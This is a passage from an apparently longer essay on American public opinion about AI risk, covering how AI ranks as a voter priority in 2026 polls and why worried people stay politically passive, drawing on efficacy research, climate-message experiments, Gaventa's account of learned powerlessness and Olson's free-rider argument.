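Polls before the November midterm elections also put AI well behind other issues. EconoTimes reports that in an AP-NORC survey of 1,119 adults on 8–12 October, 85 per cent named the economy as one of the most important issues to their vote, 84 per cent the cost of living, 69 per cent health care, 64 per cent the war with Iran and 35 per cent AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and the Iran war were the leading issues in Gallup's October survey of registered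 voters. According to EconoTimes, 47 per cent of Gallup's voters called Iran extremely important to their vote, and 30 per cent said the same of data-centre construction, which people can oppose for reasons that have little to do with AI.

People are least likely to name AI as a priority when they have to think of it themselves. In July, the Pew Research Center asked registered voters to say in their own words which one issue they most wanted to hear their local candidates for Congress discuss. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) lists every answer given by at least 4 per cent of voters, and AI is not on the list. Economic issues came to 29 per cent, government ethics and reform to 9 per cent, and immigration to 7 per cent.

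There is little data from after the election. EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a November Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 26 per cent of registered voters approved of President Trump's handling of AI, but voters can disapprove of a president's AI policy without basing their vote on it. The Economist/YouGov (2026) polled 1,685 citizens on 9–11 November and asked them to rate Trump on foreign policy, the economy, crime, and taxes and spending, but not on AI.

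### Why the figures differ so much

How much people appear to care about AI depends heavily on the question, as two Fox News polls a month apart show. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay from Free Systems, describes an April poll that asked people to name the issue most important to them. Fox filed only 1 per cent of answers under "Other", so at most 1 per cent of respondents can have named AI. In May, Fox asked registered voters how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 40 per cent said extremely urgent and 37 per cent very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

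Three-quarters of voters are very unlikely to have changed their minds within a month. An open question measures what people are already thinking about, while a question that names the issue measures their opinion of it once someone has raised it.

| Poll (2026) | What people had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April, in Free Systems | Name the most important issue | At most 1% |
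| Pew, July, in Daniller and colleagues | Name one issue for candidates to discuss | Under 4% |
| The Argument, May–June | Give their top two issues | 6% |
| AP-NORC, October, in EconoTimes | Say which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% |
| Fox News, May, in Balara | Say how urgent AI regulation is | 77% extremely or very urgent |

Much of the difference between 6 and 35 per cent comes from how many issues each person could name. When each voter can name only two, the percentages for all issues can't total more than 200, and the economy and health care take up much of that. If every voter ranked AI third, it would score zero. The AP-NORC percentages for just five issues add up to 337, so the average person named more than three of them. A list of this kind can count people like Rosa, whom a top-two question misses.

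Telling a pollster that AI regulation is important also takes little commitment. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes another AP-NORC poll from the autumn, in which about 8 in 10 adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, and most said the same about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. Respondents did not have to choose between these goals. *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* (Harbath) reports that 81 per cent of voters thought it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Because that question combined two issues, a voter who cared only about jobs could easily have agreed.

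In one Quinnipiac question, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development. That makes the support look more solid, although slower development would mainly hurt the companies. A better test would name a drawback for the person answering, such as paying more for a service they use. Free Systems argues that broad questions exaggerate how much Americans agree, because a clear partisan gap appears when pollsters ask about more specific economic policies.

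Sponsors can also get higher numbers by choosing the wording. The Future of Life Institute gave people short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before asking for their views, which may have been necessary, since few people have settled opinions about either. But it reports that two-thirds of adults thought advanced AI likely to cause significant harm "if it is developed without proper safeguards", and that result depends heavily on the condition. Its figure of 64 per cent for superhuman AI combines people who want to wait for proof of safety with people who want a permanent ban.

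Still, biased wording can't explain the high level of concern, because pollsters who aren't campaigning on the issue get similar results. Quinnipiac's 86 per cent for safety standards is higher than the institute's 73 per cent for robust regulation. *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which also wants regulation, reports a January 2026 poll in which 55 per cent of voters in states with close Senate races were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth. That figure is in line with the university polls.

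People can be concerned about an outcome without thinking it likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 per cent can reasonably be very concerned about it, so the 73 per cent in Quinnipiac's poll and the 27 per cent in The Argument's don't contradict each other. Newspapers that report the 73 per cent figure as the share of people who expect doom are misreading it.

### AI and climate change on the same lists

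In Pew's open question, neither AI nor climate change reached 4 per cent, so neither was uppermost in voters' minds. The published figures don't show which of the two came higher. Climate change has had decades of campaigning and press coverage, so its low figure suggests that AI's low priority may not be only a result of AI being new.

This is evidence against the idea that Americans are unusually indifferent to AI. With both risks, prevention requires sacrifices now and much of the harm would come much later, and voters seem to treat them similarly. The comparison also suggests that even decades of campaigning may not make such a risk the top answer to an open-ended survey question.

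Pew interviewed 3,554 adults on 6–12 July and asked which party they agreed with on each of twelve policy areas. Their answers on the two issues were very different.

| Policy area | Democrats | Republicans | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 22% | 23% | 51% |
| Environment and climate | 44% | 30% | 24% |

AI had the highest "neither" share of the twelve issues, at 51 per cent, followed by the budget deficit at 33 per cent. Voters who care about AI may have no obvious way to vote on it, whereas those who care about climate change usually know which party to choose. AI's apparently low priority could therefore come partly from the choices the parties offer.

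This result also depends on the wording. When Fox News (2026) asked in April which party would handle AI better, 51 per cent chose the Democrats and 46 per cent the Republicans, leaving only 3 per cent who chose neither. This suggests that people will pick a party when pressed, even though half of them would prefer not to.

### Whether priority rose during 2026

In June, 6 per cent of voters put AI in their top two issues, and in October, 35 per cent of adults called it one of the most important issues for their vote. These were different questions, and the arithmetic above could account for the whole increase, so the two figures don't establish that AI became a higher priority between June and October.

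Free Systems cites a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose in which AI was gaining importance faster than any other issue as of January, though it was still outside the top twenty. The essay's author asked pollsters whether the rise had continued into the spring and gathered that it hadn't. The polls by The Argument and Pew were taken too early to show any effect of the warnings in September. It is therefore quite possible that AI became a higher priority in the autumn, but showing this would require asking the same question before and after the warnings.

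Answers to some repeated poll questions about concern over AI changed little during 2026. Quinnipiac has asked several times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent said more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. In September the figure was 53 per cent, so the earlier increase had not continued.

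Annenberg's survey provides the best evidence on change because 1,241 people took part in both rounds. Between the spring and the summer, the share who said the government had done too little rose by 2.5 points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.1 to +7.2), and the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country fell by 2.4 points. Both changes could be due to chance. Opposition to local data centres was the exception, rising by about 12 points.

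Worry may have risen slightly after that. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 to 39 per cent between August and September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. A three-point change in a month could easily be noise. In the Economist/YouGov poll described by YouGov (2026), 65 per cent said around the start of June that AI was developing "too quickly", and 64 per cent said "too fast" in AP-NORC's autumn poll.

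Past polls may be a poor guide to how people would react if something goes badly wrong. Lakshya Jain, who runs political data at The Argument, compares AI with abortion. Before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular, but not how much it would hurt Republicans. People can't easily predict how much a harm will matter to them.

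### Outside the United States

The evidence from other countries is patchier. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed surveys mainly from North America and Europe. They found that people in the United States and Britain may be more concerned than optimistic, although many have mixed feelings, while people in China and India are often more positive. They warn against applying their findings elsewhere, because few surveys have covered the global South.

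Britain seems to have followed a similar course to the United States since then. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports growing worry there in September 2026, after a week of public warnings. But this poll again measures concern rather than priority. American lists of election issues can't support the claim that low priority causes weak policy in Britain, let alone in India, because they depend on what American politicians are arguing about.

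### What people have done

There is little data on what people do about AI, partly because researchers rarely ask. Dreksler and colleagues draw on a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. The vast majority are about what people think of AI, rather than how they feel or what they do. Dreksler and colleagues also point out that thoughts don't translate directly into actions.

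There is no good estimate of how many Americans have written to a member of Congress about AI, given money to a group that works on it, or gone to a protest. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, but nobody could estimate a national rate of participation from it. The petition study by Battiston and co-authors comes closer to measuring behaviour than an opinion poll does.

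Pollsters have mostly had to ask people to guess how AI policy would affect their vote. In December 2025, the campaign group Demand Progress (2025) published a questionnaire that asked whether people would be more or less likely to vote for their member of Congress if that member supported a bill blocking states from regulating AI. The question describes the member only by their position on one bill, which the previous question had just explained. In a real election, the member also has a party, an opponent and positions on other issues, such as health care. Many voters who say "less likely" would probably vote as they always do.

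The only relevant behaviour that the Annenberg Public Policy Center tracked was AI use. In the summer of 2026, about a third of adults said they had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. Of these heavy users, 29 per cent, or about one adult in ten, expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. The share of adults who had not used AI at all in the past month rose from 16 per cent in the spring to 21 per cent in the summer. Some people may have stopped using it in protest, but others may have been on holiday from work or college.

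A movement can be large in absolute terms even if its issue ranks near the bottom of every list of public priorities. The United States has roughly 170 million registered voters, so 6 per cent is about 10 million people. If one in a hundred of those wrote a letter, there would be 100,000 letters, enough to pass the invented rule in the earlier example. 商傳媒 quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for warning about advanced AI, as saying that AI is not most Americans' biggest concern and shouldn't be.

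### Which of the four people is typical

The polls fit Rosa best. Most Americans say they worry about AI and want more regulation, but they give other issues higher priority. This is true of both job loss and loss of control over AI, although more people worry about jobs.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 25 per cent of respondents were not so concerned or not concerned at all about AI threatening human survival. Some of them had presumably considered the danger and found it unconvincing, which isn't apathy. People who have never come across the idea are harder to count. Only 5 per cent of adults in Annenberg's summer survey had heard nothing at all about AI, and another 19 per cent had heard a little, but people can hear a great deal about chatbots without learning that some of their makers fear losing control of them. Some of the people who told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival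 may have first come across the idea in the poll question.

At most a few per cent of voters put AI first, so few people both rank it first and doubt that anything can be done about it. But that doubt is widespread among people with other priorities. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 per cent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and around half of the people in the Future of Life Institute's survey expected advanced AI to arrive quickly and with minimal safeguards. Some people may rank AI low partly because they don't think their vote could change what happens with it. If so, a campaign that persuaded them to rank it higher could leave them still doubting that anything can be done.

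## What keeps worried people passive

Most Americans say they worry about AI, but few seem to do anything about it. One explanation from psychology is that people act on a threat only when they also believe that action can reduce it. This belief is called efficacy. Frightened people who lack it may instead try to reduce their fear, for example by changing the subject or deciding that the experts exaggerate. If this is right, a campaign that only makes people more afraid could leave them less active than before.

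The extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte set out in 1992, is a well-known version of this idea. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge whether the threat is serious and likely to affect them, and ignore it if they think it isn't. Otherwise, they consider whether they could do anything about it and whether that would work. People who think they can act effectively try to control the danger, while the rest try to control their fear. For example, a smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung might book an appointment at a clinic, or look away and keep smoking.

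People can't avoid AI risk by changing their own habits, the way a smoker can quit cigarettes, so it matters whether they are judging their own power to act or a group's. Individual efficacy is the belief that one's own action can change the outcome, and collective efficacy is the belief that a group's can. Someone might think that 100,000 letters would get a law passed but that her own would make no difference. Someone else might think that even 100,000 letters would fail because the outcome is fixed. A story about a successful campaign might weaken the second person's fatalism, but the first person already believes that campaigns can work.

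Research on frightening messages supports only part of Witte's model. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined results from 248 samples totalling about 27,000 people. Frightening messages worked better when they also told people what they could do, but they had some effect even without that advice, and the study found no conditions under which they backfired. Much of this research concerns health, though, and people can usually get a vaccination without persuading a government to act.

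### Fear of losing work to AI

*Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) reports on 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Those who expected AI to replace jobs rather than create them were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for people's politics, social background and attitudes to technology. The average respondent leaned only slightly towards replacement, at 3.16 on a five-point scale, according to ScienceBlog's *Why Fears About Job Loss Could Destroy Democracy*. *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (Tognetti, 2026) dates the survey to April and May 2021, about a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared, so few respondents can have had anything like today's chatbots in mind.

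A single survey can't show which came first, because people who already felt let down by politics might expect employers to use AI against them. So the researchers also ran two preregistered experiments, one with 1,202 people in Britain and one with 1,200 in the United States. Some participants read that AI would replace more jobs than it created, and the rest read the opposite. In both countries, those who read about job losses reported a greater loss of trust in democracy and less willingness to engage politically with future AI developments.

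This is the best evidence that fear of AI can put people off politics, but it has gaps. The published comparison is between bad news and good news, so the effect may come from good news making people keener to take part rather than bad news making them less keen. ScienceBlog calls the effect "very large" without giving a figure. The researchers measured what people said they were willing to do, not what they did. They also didn't test why the effect occurred, as the University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a job killer negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* acknowledges. Participants may have felt helpless, or bad news may have made them more negative about everything, including politics. Granulo suggests telling people that AI's effect on work depends on democratic choices, an efficacy message that should be tested in its own experiment.

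People can lose interest in taking part in politics and still want the government to act. In the survey behind *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, 37.5 per cent of respondents thought AI would replace workers and have other bad economic effects. These respondents tended to favour taxing and regulating AI. If the same belief also makes people less willing to take part in politics, the public would support regulation in polls but rarely write to politicians about it.

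Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, measured both demand for policy and willingness to act on it. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some respondents read a statement by an invented politician. Of the 3,304 who read none, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI.

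The researchers then offered everyone a choice of three real Change.org petitions, one optimistic about AI, one pessimistic and one balanced. Almost 43 per cent of the sample, about 4,900 people, said they would sign one. At the end of the survey they could click on a link to the petition they had chosen. Roughly 340 people signed, which is about 3 per cent of the sample and one in fourteen of those who had said they would.

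Low efficacy could explain part of this gap, but so could the fact that people had to go to another website after a long questionnaire and sign publicly. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that people wouldn't worry about standing out. Some respondents probably never meant to sign and said yes because it was easy.

The invented politician's statements had different effects on what people wanted from government and on what they were willing to do. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with people who read no statement.

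| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | No significant change |

The most frightening statement raised demand for policy the most and had no detectable effect on willingness to sign, while the most reassuring one lowered both. These results don't fit the idea that fear makes people withdraw. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, therefore describes the effects of the optimistic and balanced statements better than those of the pessimistic one. The drop in willingness came from people who had no clear opinion about AI and jobs beforehand. Hearing good news, or that the matter has two sides, may have given them a reason to leave it to others.

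The pessimistic statement ended with a politician promising to fix the problem, so it doesn't purely test fear without efficacy. The effects in the table are also only on what people said they were willing to do. With about 2,700 people reading each statement and 3 per cent signing, each group would have produced only about 80 signatures, enough to detect only a large difference.

When Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, the statements' effects on their policy preferences had disappeared. Half said they had become politically active on the topic or would in future, but they mostly meant talking about it with family, friends and colleagues.

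Another way to raise alarm is to make the threat seem closer. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tried this with 2,440 American adults in an experiment summarised in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). Some participants read that experts expected "transformative AI" to cause job losses by 2026, others by 2030 and others by 2060, and a control group got no date. Taken together, the forecasts raised concern about unemployment but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The nearer dates generally worked no better than the distant one.

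According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about losing work, perhaps because it was the one they found credible. If so, the warnings about 2026 failed at the first step of Witte's model, because people didn't believe them enough to be frightened, let alone paralyzed by fear. This explanation is a guess, since Menon and Zhang didn't test how credible people found the forecasts. They did the survey in March 2024, and a forecast of rapid change may sound less far-fetched now.

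### What the climate experiments add

Efficacy is much better studied for climate change than for AI. In two sets of international surveys, covering more than 50,000 people in 48 countries, those who saw climate change as a danger were more likely to have changed their behaviour and to be willing to pay to address it. Both were less common among people who believed climate change was unstoppable, and seeing the danger made less difference in that group. This pattern would be expected if fatalism stops worried people from acting, but also if people who don't want to give anything up take comfort in thinking that nothing would help.

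Experiments can, in principle, separate these explanations. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. An exercise meant to arouse negative emotions raised willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1 per cent, the largest effect on any outcome. Most of the other effects were small. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation increased support for climate policy the most, by 2.6 points out of 100.

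The researchers also gave participants the tedious task of going through up to eight pages of numbers and picking out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page paid for a real tree. None of the eleven exercises led people to plant more trees than the control group, and several, including the one that aroused negative emotions, seemed to reduce planting.

The exercises that reduced tree planting were also the longest, so participants may just have been tired of the survey. The results therefore don't establish that fear makes people share things online and then give up. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for the time each exercise took, five exercises increased tree planting. Neither the negative-emotion exercise nor the one about effective collective action was among the five, which counts against the view that people only need to believe their action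 can work.

The exercise, which evoked negative emotions, also made participants with low to moderate belief in climate change less supportive of climate policy. Campaigners who judge a frightening message by how widely people share it would miss this loss of support.

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for efficacy. It compared the effects of 17 messages and exercises on 31,324 Americans. The most consistently effective one combined collective efficacy with emotional benefits. Participants were told that the Sunrise Movement, a group of climate activists, had helped to advance climate policy through the Inflation Reduction Act, and that taking action could make them happier and bring them closer to others. They were then asked to write about experiences of this kind.

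This message raised public advocacy, such as joining a group's mailing list or promising to go to a march, by 10 percentage points, and political advocacy, such as signing a petition or writing to a representative, by 6 points. These are changes in a score that averages several actions and promises, so they don't mean that 10 per cent more people went to a march. In follow-up experiments, the efficacy and emotional parts were each less effective alone than together. A message that combined efficacy with threat and injustice was also less effective, but it differed in other ways too, so the threat may not have been the cause.

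Many of the promises are hard to take at face value, since 65 per cent of even the control group committed to attending climate marches. Other messages did best on the two outcomes that required people to act during the survey. An appeal to patriotism was the most effective at getting people to write a letter, which the researchers delivered to their representative. It raised the odds of writing by 27 per cent, which would take the share who wrote from 41 per cent in the control group to about 47 per cent. An appeal to keep America's natural places pure and sacred raised the most money and increased financial advocacy among Republicans, whom most of the other messages hardly affected.

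Goldwert and colleagues contacted participants again two weeks later to see whether the effects lasted, but only a quarter replied, too few to tell.

Raising people's sense of efficacy doesn't always lead them to act. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison among 7,624 American adults. Participants who learned how much various actions would cut greenhouse gas emissions came to believe that the actions had more impact, but they were not consistently more willing to take them. Exercises in which people imagined the future or planned for it did more to encourage both individual actions, such as driving less, and collective ones, such as volunteering.

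One of the two American interventions may have worked better than the other because one emphasised what individuals can achieve and the other what a group can achieve. Sinclair and colleagues told people what their own actions would achieve, which for one person's car journeys is very little. The Sunrise message described a group that had won something. But the studies also differed in their samples, exercises and outcomes, and nobody has isolated the effect of this difference.

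The gap between easy and demanding actions probably carries over to AI, because Battiston and colleagues found it there too. A campaign that counts shares and promises will overestimate its support on either issue.

AI campaigners may find it harder to copy the success of the Sunrise message. They have fewer victories to describe than the climate movement, which has had decades to collect them. Climate activists also broadly agree that emissions should fall, while people who worry about AI don't agree on a policy, and it is hard to feel that action works without knowing which action to take. Personal guilt also has less influence, since using a chatbot less does little to prevent anyone from losing control of one.

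Party loyalty may limit messages about AI less than messages about climate change, because fewer Americans side with a party on AI. But participants in the 63-country experiment already believed strongly in climate change, averaging about 86 out of 100, whereas most American voters don't think AI is likely to cause extinction. If the audience for messages about AI is more like the experiment's unconvinced participants, frightening messages about extinction could reduce support for policy, though no one has shown that this happens.

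### Which warnings about AI move people

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The survey tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last overall. Existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, who found it more compelling than most groups did.

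The researchers give three reasons warnings of extinction fail: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. Another possible reason is that people doubt that anything can be done, since most can imagine a rule that protects children from chatbots more easily than one that prevents an AI takeover. Respondents may also have thought extinction unlikely. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

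It also can't show that warnings about extinction discourage anyone. When people have to rank messages against each other, one of them has to come last, even if they all work. Three messages are a small sample of what one could write about extinction. A single message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, sharply lowered the average for mental health, so better writing might have raised the score for extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues measured only which messages people preferred, not whether they would act, for example by signing a petition.

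People in their focus groups cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This is a problem for the winning theme, because a warning about jobs might lead someone with plenty of individual efficacy to protect herself, perhaps by taking an evening course in bookkeeping software, rather than write to a legislator.

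Participants in the study by Granulo and colleagues became less willing to engage in politics after reading about job losses, which also seems to conflict with the findings of Trippenbach and colleagues. But Granulo and colleagues compared bad news about jobs with good news, while Trippenbach and colleagues compared one warning with another. They could both be right if jobs are the best subject for a warning but warnings in general put people off. No study has yet tested whether they do by comparing a warning about jobs with no message and counting real actions. Battiston and colleagues came closest, and their pessimistic statement had no clear effect on willingness to sign.

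Some critics object instead that talking about extinction distracts people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in 2024 in three experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Each participant read either five headlines on one topic (catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits) or none.

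Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where people in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

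The distraction argument looks weak for individual members of the public, but it may still apply to institutions, since a small agency can struggle to staff two investigations at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also asked about supporting and signing a petition in their first study, but the results in the main article are about beliefs, so they don't establish whether either kind of headline gets people to act.

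A longer argument can change beliefs more than a headline, at least among people who choose to listen. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk about the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then discussed objections with Kestin and took questions for most of an hour. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent, and the mean from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

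People new to the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. This suggests that people who haven't heard the warnings, like the office manager, could be persuaded fairly quickly.

But a talk only reaches people who attend it, and 93 per cent of these respondents already agreed before it began that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent in a national poll in 2023 and about 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The study also had no control group, the speaker helped to write it, and people who have just listened to someone for an hour may feel some pressure to agree with him, even when they answer anonymously.

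Kestin and Soares did not measure whether people thought action could work, or whether they took any. Their main question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so a high answer doesn't show whether the person thinks anyone could stop them. Someone who comes away thinking the risk is 70 per cent might join a campaign, or might equally do nothing.

### Passivity that people learn

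All these experiments test whether a better message can make people less passive. But people may be passive because of what happened when they, or people like them, tried to change something.

In *Power and Powerlessness* (1980), John Gaventa studied a poor Appalachian valley in Kentucky and Tennessee where a British-owned company controlled much of the land. Residents had many reasons to protest but seldom did. Gaventa argued that their silence was a product of power rather than contentment or a fatalistic local culture.

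In his account, the powerful first win open fights because they have more money, jobs and legal advice to use as rewards and threats. They can then keep complaints from reaching decision-makers, so fewer open fights occur. After enough defeats, residents stop trying because they expect to lose. Eventually they may stop imagining that their situation could be different, and then they stay quiet even when nobody is threatening them. A survey at this point would find little interest in politics, and the company could cite it as proof that nobody minded.

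Privacy researchers describe something similar among internet users. *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (Draper and Turow, 2019) defines digital resignation as wanting to control what companies know about you but feeling unable to. An earlier survey by Turow, Hennessy and Draper found that more than half of American adults were resigned in this way. Resigned people click "accept" on every form, and companies can present the clicks as consent. Draper and Turow argue that companies help produce this resignation by using jargon and misleading labels.

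There are hints of this with AI. Participants in research by Trippenbach and colleagues described AI and technological change as something that happens to them. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) links dissatisfaction with regulation to the feeling that AI is uncontrollable and that existing policy isn't enough, and suggests that public unease is partly about who governs the technology. Battiston and colleagues found public demand for action in their survey, and warn that if politicians keep ignoring it, they may discourage people from taking part and reinforce apathy towards the political system. In that case, the apathy that campaigners blame for weak policy would be one of its effects.

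Gaventa's argument needs some adjustment to apply to AI. The people in his valley had lost fights over land and work, while most people have never fought an AI company. If they have learned to expect defeat, they probably learned it elsewhere, perhaps from seeing a factory close despite a petition or from years of clicking "accept". They may also have learned it from hearing AI described as inevitable. Some people are passive for reasons unrelated to power, like Tom, who doesn't mind the risk.

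It matters whether people are right to doubt that they can change things. If Congress would respond to pressure and people wrongly think it wouldn't, a good message could correct them. If they are right, a message that convinces them otherwise gives them false hope, and they may be harder to recruit after the next defeat. Psychological experiments usually measure whether people feel they can change things, not whether they actually can.

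### Telling cause from effect

None of the AI experiments described here varied fear and efficacy separately. A direct test would randomly assign people to read a warning about AI, an account of a campaign that changed a law, both, or neither, and then give them all the chance to send a real letter. If fear without efficacy makes people withdraw, those who read only the warning should send fewer letters than those who read neither.

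Such a test would have to be large because few people act. If 3 per cent of one group sign a petition and 4 per cent of another do, researchers need about 5,300 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A test with four groups would need about 21,000 people. That is nearly twice as many as Battiston and colleagues studied but fewer than took part in the American climate megastudy, so the test is feasible.

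Following the same people over time would also help show whether fatalism causes passivity or is an excuse for it. A repeated survey like Annenberg's could ask each time how worried people are, whether they think public pressure could change AI policy, and what they have done in the past three months. Fatalism looks like a cause if people lose their belief in pressure and then stop acting, and more like an excuse if they stop acting first and only later say it was hopeless.

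Researchers could test whether defeat makes people passive by comparing states where similar AI bills passed or failed by a vote or two. The outcome of such close votes is partly luck, so the people who wrote in support should be much the same in both groups of states. If those who lost write fewer letters about the next bill than those who won, despite being just as worried, then an unresponsive legislature has made them more passive.

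Testing the opposite claim, that passivity causes weak policy, requires an experiment on legislators. An organisation could pick half of a state's districts at random, recruit letter-writers there and compare how the members vote. If the extra letters change votes, silence in the other districts lost votes that letters could have won. If they don't, the organisation will know it needs something other than letters, but the defeat may also teach its volunteers to be passive, as it did Gaventa's miners.

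## Why people who agree do not organise

Free riding can keep worried people passive even when they are neither frightened nor fatalistic. Someone might want a rule on AI and think a campaign for it has a fair chance, but still leave the work to others because she will benefit from the rule whether or not she helps. If free riding is common, a public could care a great deal about AI and do almost nothing.

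### What one person gains by campaigning

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) popularised the argument that self-interested people in a large group won't voluntarily work for something they all want, even if they agree unanimously on the goal and how to reach it.

Suppose an AI safety rule would be worth $100 to each of a million people, and campaigning for it would cost each of them $10 in time and postage. If they all campaigned and the rule passed, each would be $90 better off. The table shows how one of them, Rosa, would do in each case.

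| | Rule passes | Rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa campaigns | +$90 | −$10 |
| Rosa stays at home | +$100 | $0 |

Suppose a rule would be worth $100 to each of a million people, and campaigning for it would cost each of them $10. Rosa, one of the million, saves $10 by staying home, and she is worse off for it only if her own effort would have decided whether the rule passed. If the chance of that is one in 100,000, campaigning is worth a tenth of a cent to her on average. The chance would have to be above one in ten to justify spending the $10. The other 999,999 people can make the same calculation, so nobody campaigns, and together they lose a rule worth $100 million that would have cost them $10 million.

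Daniel, the fatalist, also stays at home. Evidence that campaigns work might get him to join, but it could make Rosa even more comfortable about leaving the campaigning to others.

Olson's result depends on people being self-interested. If Rosa counted everyone's gain as well as her own, a one in 100,000 chance of winning $100 million would be worth $1,000, and she should campaign. (Nefsky's problem of collective impact is about whether people ought to contribute in such cases, while Olson asked whether they will.) Olson accepted that altruists might act for their group but thought this seldom mattered in practice. That is a big assumption about AI, since many people who worry about extinction fear for everyone, not only themselves.

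According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, some people refuse to contribute even when it would be worth the cost, because they don't want to be a "sucker" whose work others exploit. Others contribute because they want people to think well of them, though experiments suggest that this motive weakens as the group gets larger.

Even the risk of extinction may give a selfish person little reason to act. In a footnote, Olson allows that people could rationally join a mass movement if they expected an infinite benefit, because even a tiny share of it would exceed what they gave up by joining. But the benefit to one selfish person of preventing extinction is finite. Suppose Rosa values her life at $10 million, the rule would cut her chance of dying because of AI by one percentage point, and her letter has a one in a million chance of getting the rule passed.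 The letter is then worth ten cents to her.

Most of Olson's evidence is about groups that did organise, such as unions, business and professional lobbies and farm organisations, and how they did it. He also notes that the Democratic Party had no national headquarters between 1924 and 1928, although well over 500 organisations had permanent lobbies in Washington in the late 1920s. Only the last few pages cover large groups that have shared interests but no lobby, including consumers, taxpayers, migrant farm workers and people who want peace. Their lack of a lobby fits his theory, but it would also fit apathy, since most consumers may not care much about consumer policy. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires a group whose members clearly do care.

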